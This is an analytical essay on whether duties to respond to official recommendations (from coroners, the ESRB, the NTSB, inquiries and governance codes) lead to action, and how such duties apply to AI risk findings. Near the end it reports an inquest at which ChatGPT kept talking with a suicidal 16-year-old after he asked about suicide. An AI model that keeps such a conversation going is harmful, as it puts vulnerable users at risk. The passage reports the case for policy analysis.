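The obvious objection to comply or explain is that a recipient can meet the duty with a few lines of stock prose. The corporate evidence shows that many companies did this for years, and coroners receive similarly generic replies. Defenders of the rule respond that explanations become hard to fake once someone competent assesses them and an audience cares about the answer.

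The part of this reply about assessors is fairly convincing. The ESRB's assessors could ask for missing facts and compare one authority's account with another's, and either check would have exposed stock wording. To do this, they needed the ability to go back to the recipient, independent information and enough time. By law, coroners cannot go back to the recipient, and the DNFSB is now short of independent information. A well-written letter would easily satisfy an assessor who had a formal duty to judge but no access to the facts.

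The part of the argument about audiences is weaker. Shareholders have money at stake and more power over a company than bereaved families have over a hospital, yet Arcot and colleagues still found many standard explanations. This may be partly because of who the shareholders are. The Institute of Directors' *From principles to prosperity*, by a former supporter of comply or explain at the fund manager Standard Life Investments, argues that large index funds own shares in thousands of companies and cannot engage closely with each. It adds that a company departing from any of the Code's 41 provisions risks angering shareholders and the press, "so why bother?" The article proposes dropping the choice between complying and explaining, and having every company explain how it applies the Code's principles.

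An audience that punishes refusals without reading the reasons pushes recipients towards accepting recommendations, even when they are right to refuse. Accepting a recommendation doesn't always lead to action, and a declaration of compliance gets less scrutiny than a refusal. The Department of Energy's undelivered commitments are a more serious example of this problem because the recommendations it accepted concern nuclear safety.

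| System | Deadline | Who judges the reasons | If the reasons are inadequate | Recent results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESRB | Set in each recommendation | The ESRB, through a team of assessors | It informs the European Parliament and Council | 28 of 31 authorities "fully compliant", 24 of them after explaining inaction on the main part |
| Financial Policy Committee | As soon as reasonably practicable | Nobody formally; refusals are public | A binding direction, on some subjects only | Two recommendations outstanding in June 2026, one outside the duty |
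| DNFSB | 45 days, extendable to 90 | The Board, which can reaffirm its advice | A second, reasoned decision that goes to Congress | None of the commitments due on open recommendations delivered by July 2026 |
| UK Corporate Governance Code | Annual report | Shareholders, with yearly FRC reviews | Questions, votes against directors, share sales | 25 of 100 companies departed from a provision; explanations clearer |

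In this comparison, the quality of the assessor seems to matter more than the strictness of the procedure. The nuclear rules are the most demanding of the four, with fixed deadlines, a compulsory yes or no and a second round of argument. Yet they currently produce the worst results, because the board has a single member and the other side controls the documents. The ESRB has looser rules and a small team that checks the answers. It also treats a good reason for not complying as equal to compliance, which removes much of the temptation to pretend to comply. As a result, its headline figure combines action with justified inaction, though the ESRB could easily publish the two separately.

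This conclusion is tentative because the cases are few and differ in many other ways. The subject of the ESRB's recommendation was fairly uncontroversial, and full compliance required very little of most recipients. The three official systems also bind only public bodies. The evidence on companies comes from the Code, whose provisions are general rules for all listed companies rather than warnings about a danger found at a particular one. Shareholders have a reason to care who chairs the board, but less reason to press for a safety measure that would protect strangers at the company's expense.

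### The Infected Blood Inquiry's request

An issuer can also ask a recipient to comply or explain when no law requires it. The Infected Blood Inquiry investigated how the NHS gave thousands of patients blood and blood products contaminated with HIV and hepatitis viruses. Its chair, Sir Brian Langstaff, reported on 20 May 2024 and made 12 recommendations. In the last, he asked the government either to commit to implementing the others within a year or to explain why not. The Institute for Government pointed out that there is "almost nothing in place to hold government to account" once an inquiry has reported, and that similar recommendations on candour and patient safety from earlier inquiries had not brought about change.

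When the government responded in December 2024, the minister told the UK Parliament that it accepted all of the recommendations in full or in principle. The accompanying *Government Response to the Infected Blood Inquiry*, which the UK Government published on behalf of the devolved governments as well as itself, says that "the vast majority" were accepted in this way. The final response followed in May 2025, as Langstaff had asked, and by then the UK and devolved governments had accepted every recommendation in full or in principle. In July 2025 the government added an online dashboard, the UK Government's *Infected Blood Inquiry page* (2025), which lists who is responsible for each recommendation and how they responded.

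The government met the deadline and did not formally refuse any recommendation, but it accepted some only "in principle". In December 2024 this meant that ministers agreed with the spirit of a recommendation but still had to work out whether it was deliverable and what it would cost in the long term. In May 2025 some of the recommendations still depended on future spending decisions by the health department. Langstaff had offered two options, to commit or to give reasons, and accepting in principle combined elements of both. The government did explain why it was accepting particular recommendations only in principle, which was more explanation than Eric Pickles's department gave after the Lakanal House fire.

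The government responded more directly to the inquiry's additional report on compensation in 2025. According to the Hepatitis C Trust's *Government and IBCA respond to Infected Blood Inquiry* (2025), the government immediately accepted seven of the 15 recommendations addressed to it and promised to consult on the other eight. The compensation authority accepted all the recommendations about its own operations. A promise to consult is still neither a commitment nor a refusal, but it is easier to check than an acceptance in principle, because a patient group can see whether the consultation happens and what the government then decides.

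## Whether a duty to reply leads to more action

Even when a recipient keeps its promise, outsiders cannot easily find out whether it would have acted anyway. Researchers who study coroners' recommendations face the same problem. Recipients often do what the coroner recommended, whether or not they have to reply. The published rates of action seem to depend more on what researchers counted than on whether recipients had to reply. A duty to reply may well lead to some extra action, but the Australian and New Zealand figures cannot show how much.

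### What a study would have to compare

The effect of a response duty is the share of recommendations that recipients act on when they must reply, minus the share they would have acted on if they did not have to reply. Nobody can observe the second share directly.

The effect of a duty to reply is easy to confuse with the effect of the recommendation itself. If a hospital changes its procedures because the coroner's reasoning convinced it, and would have done so without having to write back, the duty did not lead to more action.

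The best test would be an experiment in which an issuer randomly chose which recipients had to reply. This is impossible when a law binds everyone at once, but an issuer could still experiment with follow-up, such as by asking a random half of recipients for a progress report after a year. Without an experiment, researchers could compare the change in a place that adopts a duty with the change over the same years in a similar place that does not. Suppose recipients in one state acted on 40% of recommendations before a duty and 55% after it, while the figure in a neighbouring state with no duty rose from 40% to 50%. The first state's figure would probably have risen by 10 percentage points without the duty, so researchers would attribute the other five to it.

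Such a study would have to measure action in the same way in both places, without relying on replies. A duty produces replies, and these record actions that nobody would otherwise have written down, so the measured rate could rise without any change in behaviour. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of recommendations acted on, at the conventional 5% significance level, the study would also need about 385 recommendations in each group, and more if many went to the same organisations. The Coroners Court of Victoria (2026) reports that the state's coroners made 239 recommendations in the year to September 2025.

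### What recipients did in Victoria

The 2014 survey by Sutherland and colleagues is the most detailed of these studies, but it has no comparison group. It covers the first 33 months of Victoria's duty, from November 2009. In that time coroners sent recommendations to 228 recipients, counting an organisation once for each case. The researchers left out 75 recipients, including 34 entries for three organisations that had declined to take part. They surveyed the other 153, on average 13 months after the recommendation arrived, and 90 (59%) answered.

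The 90 organisations had received 164 recommendations arising from 86 deaths. For each recommendation, the researchers asked whether the organisation had done what the coroner wanted, had done it but for another reason, or had not done it.

| What the organisation reported | Recommendations | Share of 164 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted: it acted in response to the recommendation | 60 | 37% |
| Supplanted: it took the action, but for another reason | 59 | 36% |
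| Rejected: it did not take the action | 45 | 27% |

Recipients accepted 60 of the 164 recommendations, or 37%, a figure that opponents of the duty can cite. Another 59 were supplanted, which left the recipients with nothing to do, so it is unfair to count those as failures to act. Without them, recipients accepted 60 of 105, or 57%. For someone who only wants to know whether the coroner's remedy was in place, the relevant figure is the accepted and supplanted recommendations combined, which is 119 of 164, or 73%. None of these rates measures the effect of the duty.

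The figure of 60 is also slightly too high as a count of completed action, because for nine of these recommendations the organisation had decided to act but was still working out how. Leaving them out gives 51, or 31% of the total. Organisations had mostly provided training or education (36 of the 60) or changed policies, procedures or standards (28), and had modified equipment or a product in only five cases. An organisation can truthfully report that it has trained its staff even if the training changes very little.

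The reasons organisations gave for the 59 supplanted recommendations suggest that coroners have some influence before they write anything. Organisations most often cited their own internal investigation (28) or the death itself (24), but they cited the coroner's investigation for 12 and the expectation of a recommendation for six. Those last two groups may overlap because organisations could give several reasons, so the coroner's involvement prompted action on between 12 and 18 recommendations. Together with the 60 accepted recommendations, coroners influenced action on 44% to 48% of the total, by the recipients' own account. This is good evidence for holding inquests, but it is little help in judging whether compulsory replies lead to more action.

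### How much credit the duty can take

The best evidence for the duty is that respondents called the compulsory, published reply an important reason for 31 of the 60 acceptances. They also called preventing injury or death an important reason for 56 of the 60. Both reasons must therefore have applied in at least 27 of the 31 cases, so the duty was rarely the only important reason.

Taken at face value, these answers are compatible with an effect of anything from zero to 19 percentage points. If the duty was decisive in all 31 cases, recipients would have accepted only 29 recommendations without it, or 18% of the total instead of 37%. If it was decisive in none, they would have accepted the same 60. The true effect is probably well below 19 points, because many organisations also had a better reason to act.

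The reasons organisations gave for rejecting recommendations suggest that a duty to reply has limits. They said that 18 of the 45 rejected recommendations were logistically unworkable, 16 were irrelevant to their operations and 11 were not economically viable. They called only three unclear. A duty to reply would not make a recommendation easier to carry out. It might embarrass an organisation that is using cost as an excuse, but the researchers did not check the reasons, so the number of excuses is unknown.

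Replying was fairly cheap for most organisations. Of the 90, 71 put the cost below A$20,000, including 20 that put it at zero, though one put it above A$100,000. Acting cost more. Of 74 organisations that had carried out at least some of what coroners recommended, 42 put the cost below A$50,000, 11 put it between A$50,000 and A$500,000, and one put it above A$1 million. Spending a few thousand dollars on a reply is worthwhile if it makes an organisation consider a danger properly, but harder to justify if the organisation has already removed the danger, as it had for more than a third of these recommendations.

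Coroners made their recommendations an average of 34.8 months after the death. Sutherland and colleagues suggest that this delay helps explain why so many were supplanted. This is plausible, although the average delay was almost the same for accepted (35 months), rejected (35) and supplanted recommendations (34), so slower cases were apparently no more likely to be supplanted. Delay could still matter if organisations that act on their own initiative usually do so within the first few months, since even a fairly quick coroner would then be too late.

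### Who was missing from the survey

The researchers surveyed only organisations that had replied to the coroner, so the figures leave out inaction by those that ignored the coroner. More importantly, every organisation in the sample was under the duty, so the researchers could not compare them with organisations that were not. Ministers, who receive recommendations but are exempt from replying, could have provided a rough comparison, but the survey did not include them. The two groups would still have differed, though, because coroners probably ask ministers for bigger things, such as changes in the law.

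Another 63 organisations did not answer the survey. On the deliberately harsh assumption that they received recommendations at the same rate as the others and accepted none, the acceptance rate would be about 22%, not 37%. The organisations that answered were similar to the rest in type, size and location, but the two groups may not have been equally willing to act.

Sutherland and colleagues treat 37% as an upper bound, because organisations may exaggerate how responsive they are, and they state that their study "was not an evaluation" of the duty.

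### Victoria before the duty

An earlier study, done before Victoria had a response duty, offers a possible baseline. In *Coronial reform and preventing Indigenous death*, Watterson, Brown and McKenzie (2008) examined what happened to 484 recommendations from 185 cases across every Australian state and territory except Queensland.

Sutherland and colleagues put the Victorian rate at 39%, but a review of their study, Civil Liberties Australia's *Coronial inquests should be saving lives*, puts it at 27%, the lowest in the study. The most likely explanation is that the 27% counts only recommendations that organisations implemented in full, since Sutherland and colleagues say their figure includes partial acceptance. The higher figure could also leave out recommendations whose outcome was unknown, but that would raise 27% to 41%, slightly above the reported 39%.

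The two studies are compatible with a large rise, a large fall or no change in how often organisations acted on recommendations after the duty began. Organisations implemented 39% of the earlier Victorian recommendations, but the outcome of another 34% was unknown, so the true rate before the duty was between 39% and 73%. After 2009, organisations accepted 37% of recommendations, or 73% if one includes those that were supplanted. Watterson and colleagues also did not report how they decided that an organisation had implemented a recommendation, so there is no way to count the later ones on the same basis.

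The differences between states look more promising for supporters of a duty. The rates below are from Civil Liberties Australia, and the descriptions of the law are from the Queensland Ombudsman's *The Coronial Recommendations Project* (2006).

| Jurisdiction | Rate of implementation | Duty to reply in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Capital Territory | 70% | Deaths in custody only |
| Northern Territory | 65% | Public agencies and police, for all recommendations |
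| South Australia | 52% | Deaths in custody only |
| Western Australia | 50% | None |
| New South Wales | 48% | None |
| Tasmania | 41% | None |
| Victoria | 27% | None |

The three jurisdictions with some kind of duty have the three highest rates, averaging 62%, compared with 42% for the rest. If the duty were unrelated to the ranking, the chance of these three ranking highest would be 1 in 35.

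However, two of the three duties applied only to deaths in custody, while the study covered deaths of all kinds. The Northern Territory's broader duty was still recent in December 2006, so some of the recommendations there may be older than the duty. South Australia's rate is almost the same as that of Western Australia, which had no such duty. The two jurisdictions with the highest rates also have small populations, which may make it easier for a coroner to get an official's attention.

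Missing information could also explain part of the gap. The outcome was unknown for 18% of recommendations nationally, about half the share in Victoria. An agency that must reply has to record what it did, so it can give researchers that information if they ask. Among Victorian recommendations with a known outcome, organisations fully or partly accepted 59%, which makes the state look much less unusual.

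Some authorities told the researchers that they had not implemented a recommendation because the law did not require them to respond. That does not justify refusing, but it suggests that some organisations feel free to ignore recommendations they do not have to answer. Agencies in places without a duty also lost or neglected some recommendations because they had no adequate system for following them up. A response duty would probably have helped in both situations, though the review does not report how common they were.

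### Queensland's high rate without a duty

Evidence from Queensland suggests that agencies can act on many recommendations without a duty to reply. The state's Ombudsman reviewed 72 inquest reports from 2002 and 2003, when public agencies did not have to answer coroners. Sutherland and colleagues cite the review as finding that agencies had fully or partly implemented 68% of recommendations. In the Ombudsman's own table, however, 63 of 105 agency responses (60%) reported implementation, 46 in full and 17 in part. It is unclear where the 68% came from.

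Queensland's 60% includes both action that agencies took because of a recommendation and action they had already taken. It is therefore fairer to compare it with Victoria's 73%, which includes supplanted recommendations, than with the 37% that Victorian organisations accepted after the duty began. Victoria is 13 points ahead on this measure. These figures do not show that the duty caused the difference, because the Queensland review covers only public agencies and counts each agency's response separately, while the Victorian survey counts recommendations and includes some private bodies.

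Queensland is a poor example of a place without a duty to reply, because the Ombudsman in effect imposed a one-off duty when he collected the information. He wrote to every agency and asked whether it had considered the recommendation, what it had done and, if it had done nothing, why. Every agency answered, and he did not have to use his legal powers to demand evidence.

In 19% of cases, the agency first learned of the recommendation from the Ombudsman's letter. One such agency was a council in regional Queensland, which had never received a coroner's recommendation to cut the speed limit to 80 kilometres an hour at the site of a fatal road accident. After the Ombudsman sent it the recommendation, the council improved drivers' view at the intersection. It declined to lower the speed limit, explaining in its letter that it thought doing so would be inconsistent with how Queensland sets speed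 limits.

This is probably the clearest evidence that asking for a reply can lead to action, because the council did something about the intersection only after somebody wrote to it. But it is one case, and reliable post might have achieved the same thing. By the time of the review, a new Act already required coroners to send their recommendations to the minister and the head of the agency concerned. If the problem is that letters are not arriving, requiring coroners to send them properly is a simpler remedy than a response duty, though a missing reply does alert the coroner to a problem.

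The Ombudsman's audit did not really show that the lack of a duty made the coronial system less effective, although he concluded that it had. Every agency in the audit was free not to reply, so it could not compare agencies with and without a duty. His other evidence included praise from the Northern Territory's deputy coroner, but this was about replies rather than action: the deputy coroner said that the duty there had worked "extremely well" and that agencies now responded to every recommendation.

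### Voluntary replies in New Zealand and Canada

New Zealand, where nobody had to reply to a coroner's recommendations, provides a comparison from roughly the same time as the Victorian survey. In *Harnessing the Full Potential of Coroners' Recommendations*, Mok (2014) selected 124 findings, most of them from between April 2012 and January 2013, and asked public agencies and private organisations what they had done about the 154 recommendations in them. Recipients had substantively implemented 57% of the recommendations, and had partly implemented another 17% or scheduled them for further consultation. Most agencies had considered the recommendations and offered a response.

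The total of 74% is almost the same as Victoria's 73%. Mok's count, like the broader Victorian one, includes some measures that were already in place. Recommendations about public education, for example, did well largely because agencies were running such campaigns before the inquiry.

The duty appears to add nothing on these figures, but the comparison is too loose to establish that. Mok included 24 findings that the Ministry of Justice had listed as of public interest, and publicity may have prompted recipients to act on those. A further consultation also falls short of an action. However, Mok checked supporting documents from public agencies, which she obtained under the freedom of information law, whereas the Victorian figures rely on what organisations reported in a survey.

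Some New Zealand recommendations failed for reasons that a duty to reply would quickly have exposed. Several never reached the right organisation or got lost in its bureaucracy. After the death of William McLay, a coroner recommended licensing the hire of stud and bolt guns, but the Minister of Consumer Affairs had no power to set up such a scheme. The minister wrote back to explain this, although no law required a reply. Under a response duty, coroners would always receive such corrections.

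Ontario's coroners also rely on voluntary replies. According to the Office of the Chief Coroner's *2026 coroners inquests verdicts and recommendations* (2026), the office asks recipients to say within six months whether they have implemented a recommendation and, if not, why. In 2012 the office received replies from an average of 80% of the organisations it asked. In Victoria, where a reply is compulsory, the response rate was 96% in a more recent period. Compulsion may therefore add a modest number of replies, but organisations that don't answer a voluntary request may also be the least likely to act when a reply is compulsory. Recipients in Ontario assess their own progress, so the province's records are little better than replies as evidence of action.

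Even a high implementation rate for the US Government Accountability Office's recommendations would not show that a duty to reply leads to more action. The office audits federal agencies for Congress, which sets their budgets. Agencies must answer its recommendations, and it keeps checking whether they have acted. The duty covers all of the agencies, so there is no exempt group to compare them with. An agency might act because it has to reply, but it might also act because auditors will return to the subject or because it fears an unpleasant hearing.

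Comparing recipients' records can make a duty to reply look harmful. The Federal Aviation Administration, which must reply to transport safety recommendations, has a worse record of acting on them than recipients as a whole, many of whom have no such duty. This comparison is crude because the agency often has to write a regulation before it can act.

### Other reasons why recipients act

The content of a recommendation probably affects whether recipients act more than a duty to reply does. Mok found that recipients often moved quickly on limited changes, such as new signs or a specific protocol. Proposals for wide-ranging legal or regulatory change tended to get standard responses and had little prospect of success. A coroner who recommended only road signs would have a high implementation rate, with or without a duty to reply, but might prevent fewer deaths than one who occasionally got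 a law changed.

Victoria's coroners may also have written better recommendations while the duty was in force. The state's Coroners Prevention Unit helps them write feasible recommendations based on evidence. If organisations accepted more recommendations as a result, the increase would wrongly appear to be an effect of the duty in a simple before-and-after study.

Consultation probably also affects whether recipients act, because a recipient that has helped to design a remedy has less reason to reject it. In 69% of Queensland responses, agencies said they had no chance to contribute before the coroner made the recommendation. When agencies had not implemented a recommendation, their most common complaint was that they had never heard of it, followed by the complaint that the coroner had not been well informed. In Victoria, by contrast, 53 of 90 organisations said they had been able to give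 the coroner information, and 40 of those felt the coroner had considered their views. In some Ontario cases, the coroner can invite the parties to an informal conference to agree on preventive measures, and many prefer this to giving evidence at an inquest.

Better consultation could nevertheless make the statistics look worse. If a coroner talks to a hospital early and learns that it has already replaced a faulty device, the coroner will not recommend the replacement. If the Victorian survey had included no supplanted recommendations, which call for action already taken, the share of remedies in place would have been 57% instead of 73%, although the same number of organisations would have acted.

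The effect of publicity is harder to separate from that of the duty, because Victoria publishes both the recommendations and the replies. In the survey, organisations said online publication of the recommendation was an important reason for 22 of the 60 acceptances. A state could publish recommendations without requiring replies, and might get some of the same benefit. In other places publicity depends on journalists, who may have lost interest in a death by the time the inquest ends.

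Repeating a recommendation may also lead to action, though people disagree. Medical Xpress (2014) reported on a University of Otago study in which 324 of 1,644 recommendations by New Zealand coroners were identical repeats, 201 of them about drowning. Of 79 organisations, 61 said the cumulative effect might help uptake, while coroners felt ignored. Both could be right if organisations act only after several warnings. A response duty might prompt earlier action by making organisations explain themselves after the first warning.

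These explanations do not rule out an effect of the duty, and some may describe how it has that effect. An organisation that must answer within three months has a reason to record the recommendation, assign someone to consider it and find out whether it is practicable. But the duty does not ensure that organisations do these things, and the British housing department had no system for doing them when it promised to revise its fire guidance after Lakanal House, even though it was legally obliged to reply.

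If a duty to reply increases action, it probably does so mainly among organisations that would otherwise have lost the recommendation or never considered it. It probably has much less effect on organisations that have studied the proposal and found it unworkable. If so, the effect should be larger where record-keeping is poor and smaller where coroners already consult recipients and follow up on their letters. The evidence fits this fairly well, but the studies were not designed to test it.

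### A case that does not depend on the numbers

Another argument for a duty to reply, which UNSW's *Time to act on Aboriginal deaths* (2009) attributes to Watterson and colleagues, is that if a recommendation is important enough to make, it is important enough to answer. An inquest costs a lot of public money and is painful for the family, who deserve to know what came of it. This justifies a duty to reply even if the duty never changes a recipient's decision. Their further claim that a universal duty could save many lives needs separate support.

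Victoria's politicians have argued over that claim. Sue Pennicuik, a Greens member of the state parliament, moved the 2008 amendment that created the duty. In *Coronial recommendations* (2016), she complained that there was little follow-up after the first reply. When she asked ministers whether departments had done what they promised, some referred her to the published reply, which she had already read. She called for an independent body to track implementation, as the retiring state coroner had also suggested.

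The Attorney-General answered that the existing law was effective and reduced preventable deaths, and that the Ombudsman could already investigate public authorities. He made the reasonable point that the duty put pressure on organisations to assess recommendations promptly, but he gave no figures to show that it had reduced deaths. In the 2014 survey he cited, fewer than half of the organisations (43 of 90) expected the new system to reduce deaths.

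The court's more recent figures show that a duty can get almost every recommendation answered without organisations becoming more willing to accept them. According to the Coroners Court of Victoria (2023), 61% of the replies to recommendations from the year to June 2023 accepted the recommendation in full, and 17% said that it was under consideration. For the year to September 2025, full acceptances had fallen to 52% and undecided replies had risen to 23%, even though the court had waited slightly longer before counting. Only one old reply was still overdue.

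Refusals made up 6% of replies in both years, far below the 27% of recommendations that organisations in the 2014 survey had not acted on. The two figures cover different recommendations, so the gap does not prove that organisations are breaking their promises, but it is large enough to investigate. The court could start with the 147 replies from the latest year that accepted a recommendation in full, and ask each organisation for evidence of what it has done since.

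## Which AI risk findings must be answered today

Duties to respond to coroners and transport investigators predate AI chatbots, but some can apply to AI risk findings. An AI risk finding is a specific conclusion by an evaluator, auditor, investigator or official body that an AI system or its developer's safeguards pose a danger. Newer AI laws mostly require developers to publish documents and report incidents rather than respond to other people's findings, so developers can lawfully ignore most of what outsiders find out about their systems.

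The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Who makes the finding | Must the developer answer it? | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Coroner in England and Wales | Yes, if the coroner sends a PFD report | A written reply within 56 days, normally published |
| US transport investigators | No | Only the Secretary of Transportation must reply, within 90 days |
| The EU's scientific panel on AI | No | The panel alerts the European Commission, which may then question the developer |
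| Safety employee of a large developer in California | Yes, but only to the employee | A monthly update on the company's investigation and actions |
| Independent auditor in Illinois | Not yet | Audits start in 2028 |
| Outside evaluator | No | Any reply is voluntary |

### A coroner's concern about ChatGPT

Luca Cella Walker, a 16-year-old from Hampshire, died by suicide on 4 May 2025. The Guardian's *Teenager died after asking ChatGPT* (2026) describes his inquest, held in Winchester in March 2026. A police officer told the court that Luca had asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for advice about suicide in the hours before he died. The chatbot had pointed him towards sources of help but had continued the conversation. The court also heard that a culture of bullying at his school had damaged his mental health, and that his parents had not known he was struggling.

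The coroner, Christopher Wilkinson, said he was concerned about the impact of AI software, but The Guardian reported that he felt unable to act because of its growing scope.

That reason is puzzling because the duty to send a PFD report has no exception for fast-spreading technologies. A report can go to a company as well as to a hospital, and OpenAI has the power to change ChatGPT.

Wilkinson would only have needed to state that a chatbot had continued such a conversation with a 16-year-old and that this might happen again. Coroners are not allowed to propose remedies, so he did not need to know what OpenAI should change, let alone how to solve the problem of AI in general.

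He may have had better reasons than the newspaper's paraphrase suggests. Since the High Court's decision about Nile Dillon's death in prison, a coroner may consider whether there is a realistic prospect that the recipient will act. He may also have thought OpenAI was already dealing with the danger. Particle.news' *Inquest Says Teen Bypassed ChatGPT Safeguards Before Suicide* reports that the company said it was updating ChatGPT to detect distress better and direct users to support.

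But a statement to journalists is a poor substitute for a reply to a PFD report, because a company can choose which of the coroner's concerns to mention and does not have to give dates. A reply would have had to contain a timetable for action or reasons for doing nothing, and Luca's parents could have compared it with what the company did next.

An AI developer would have to reply to a PFD report about a death involving its chatbot, but no coroner appears to have sent a developer a PFD report about its AI system. The nearest published case is Gritt's report to Google about Leo Barber, which concerned a website and access to data.

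The law firm Hill Dickinson expects, in *AI in healthcare and implications for inquests*, that coroners may need to consider PFD reports when AI contributes to an unsafe decision, for example by misclassifying a patient's symptoms or failing to flag an emergency. Coroners may find it easier to start with the hospital that used the tool, the obvious recipient, but the hospital might have little idea why the tool made the mistake. A coroner could also write to the supplier. The firm advises healthcare organisations to keep usage logs and version histories. Without these records, a coroner might be unable to establish what the system did, and so would have no finding that anyone could be asked to answer.

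### Tesla and the recommendations of 2017

Car makers have received formal recommendations about automation for much longer than chatbot developers have. In 2016 a Tesla Model S hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's owner died. The car was using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but relies on the driver to watch the road. Jalopnik's *Are The Feds Actually Thinking About Regulating Tesla?* quotes a letter in which the NTSB recalled two recommendations it had sent Tesla on 28 September 2017. In H-17-41, the NTSB asked the company to limit where drivers could use Autopilot, and in H-17-42 it asked for a better way of checking that they were paying attention.

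Tesla had still not replied to the Board's recommendations after four years, and on 25 October 2021 the Board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, to complain (Krisher, 2021, *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*). Five other car makers that received similar recommendations had all replied within the 90 days that the Board asks for, and the Board had graded their replies acceptable, according to techyes' *Tesla ntsb inaction autopilot safety recommendations* (2021), which appears to be a copy of a news report.

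Tesla's silence was legal because companies do not have to answer the Board. Tesla had also made Autopilot warn drivers more often when they took their hands off the wheel. But without a letter, the Board could not tell whether Tesla meant the extra warnings as its answer to H-17-42, or whether it had considered and rejected limiting where Autopilot works. A company with good reasons to reject the recommendations could have explained them in a page or two.

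NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) lists H-17-42 as still open for all six companies in March 2026, graded "Open, Acceptable Response" for five and "Open, Unacceptable Response" for one. The report does not name the company with the unacceptable grade, but it is presumably Tesla. The grade does not show whether the company has replied since 2021, because the Board can use it both for silence and for a refusal it finds unconvincing.

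The other five all replied on time, but an acceptable response to an open recommendation is still only a plan to act. Eight and a half years later, the Board had not closed H-17-42 for any of them, though some may have made most of the changes. Someone who judged the recommendation by its response rate would have called it a success by the end of 2017.

The same report suggests that forcing Tesla to reply might not have achieved much more. After the Williston crash, the Board also asked the Department of Transportation to define what data cars should record about their automated systems (H-17-37). The law required the Secretary to answer that recommendation. The Board asked the department's car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to build on the definition (H-17-39) and to make manufacturers report crashes in a standard format (H-17-40). In 2026 the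 Board closed all three recommendations, rated the action on them unacceptable, and replaced them with a new recommendation on recording data.

The five companies got better grades than the department, even though only the department had to reply to the Board. The comparison isn't a fair test of the duty to reply, because the car makers did not have to write regulations. The regulator had also done part of what the Board wanted. An order it first issued in 2021 requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, which covers many elements of H-17-40.

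That order has a weakness that also matters for AI laws. Manufacturers can report only the crashes they know about, and the Board found that they differ widely in how they learn of them. Ford's cars, for example, did not send the company direct evidence of a crash, such as an airbag inflating. The Board concluded that the regulator's data were probably incomplete. An outside investigator can find what a manufacturer has missed, which is a good reason to require companies to answer findings as well as report incidents.

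### The new recommendations to Ford

The Board's 2026 report concerns two crashes involving BlueCruise, a Ford system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads. In February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary car at about 74 miles an hour in San Antonio, Texas, killing the stationary car's driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia at about 72 miles an hour, killing both of their drivers. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked before the impact in either crash.

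The drivers were partly to blame. The San Antonio driver was looking at the car's touchscreen, and the Philadelphia driver was impaired, speeding and probably using a phone. But the Board also found faults in the camera system meant to make sure drivers watch the road. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver glanced at the road three times, for a total of one second, and each glance reset the timer for the next warning. To understand the Philadelphia crash, investigators had a driver in a similar car look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The system recorded him as looking through the windscreen.

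In letters dated 14 April, NTSB (2026) made one new recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, three to NHTSA and two to Ford. It asked Ford to do the following in new vehicles:

- warn drivers about repeated short distractions, tell a glance at the road from a glance at a phone in front of it, and give warnings soon enough to keep drivers' eyes on the road (H-26-5); and
- keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and limit how far drivers can use the system to exceed the speed limit (H-26-6).

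In all three letters, the Board says it "would appreciate a response within 90 days", which meant by 13 July. The Secretary must reply by law and Ford need not, but the Secretary's letter does not mention the legal duty. Whether NHTSA must reply is as unclear as whether the Federal Aviation Administration must.

The letter to Ford contains a useful rule that other issuers could copy. The Board makes all correspondence about its recommendations public and treats a reply marked "confidential" as no reply. It also warns Ford about letterheads and email systems that add such a label automatically. Google's reply to the coroner about Leo Barber was headed "Confidential", so it would not have counted as a reply under this rule.

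In its first public reaction, Ford pointed out that one of the Mach-E drivers was impaired by alcohol and said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration", Shepardson reported. NHTSA said it would review them and was already conducting three investigations into BlueCruise. Neither announced a decision. If Ford sent the Board the same statement, that would at most confirm it had received the letter.

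A fuller answer would be fairly easy to check because the recommendations are so specific. An engineer could repeat the phone test in a new Ford, though it would be harder to tell why the result had changed. Since July 2026 the European Union has required all new vehicles to warn distracted drivers, and European safety tests already give credit for detecting phone use and repeated short glances. Ford sells cars in Europe, so it may improve its system for reasons that have little to do with the Board. The European rules and tests would then have supplanted the recommendation, at least in part.

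A missing reply can also be a sign that the recipient isn't interested. In 2020 the Board asked SAE International, a private organisation that writes engineering standards, to work with NHTSA on standards for systems that monitor drivers. By 2026, nearly six years later, the recommendation was still graded "Open, Await Response". NHTSA had told the Board in July 2025 that SAE International had shown little interest, and that NHTSA could write the standards without help. The Board then dropped the idea of a joint effort and asked NHTSA to require better monitoring directly. If SAE International had had a duty to reply, the Board might have learned within three months that it wasn't interested.

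### Incidents and expert alerts in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI systems by how risky their uses are. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Act imposes extra duties on developers of the most capable of these, which it calls models "with systemic risk".

Much of the Act does not yet apply. The EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, such as those used in education or the courts, until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The rules for general-purpose models already apply. A voluntary Code of Practice explains in more detail how developers can meet them.

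Article 55 of the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must cover the incident and possible corrective measures. The Code sets the deadlines for companies that have signed it. They send a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the type of harm (ten days for a death). They then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

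Under the Code, the company's report describes what happened, what caused it and what the company has done or intends to do, much like a good reply to a coroner. The company must also keep sending updates, whereas the recipient of a PFD report replies only once. But reporting depends on what the developer knows or suspects. There may be no report if an outsider finds a danger that has not yet harmed anyone, or if the developer does not believe that its model played a part.

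Under Article 90 of the Act, the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office can send the Office a "qualified alert" when the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must give reasons and describe the facts. This alert is the closest thing in the Act to an official warning from an expert body, but the developer does not have to answer it.

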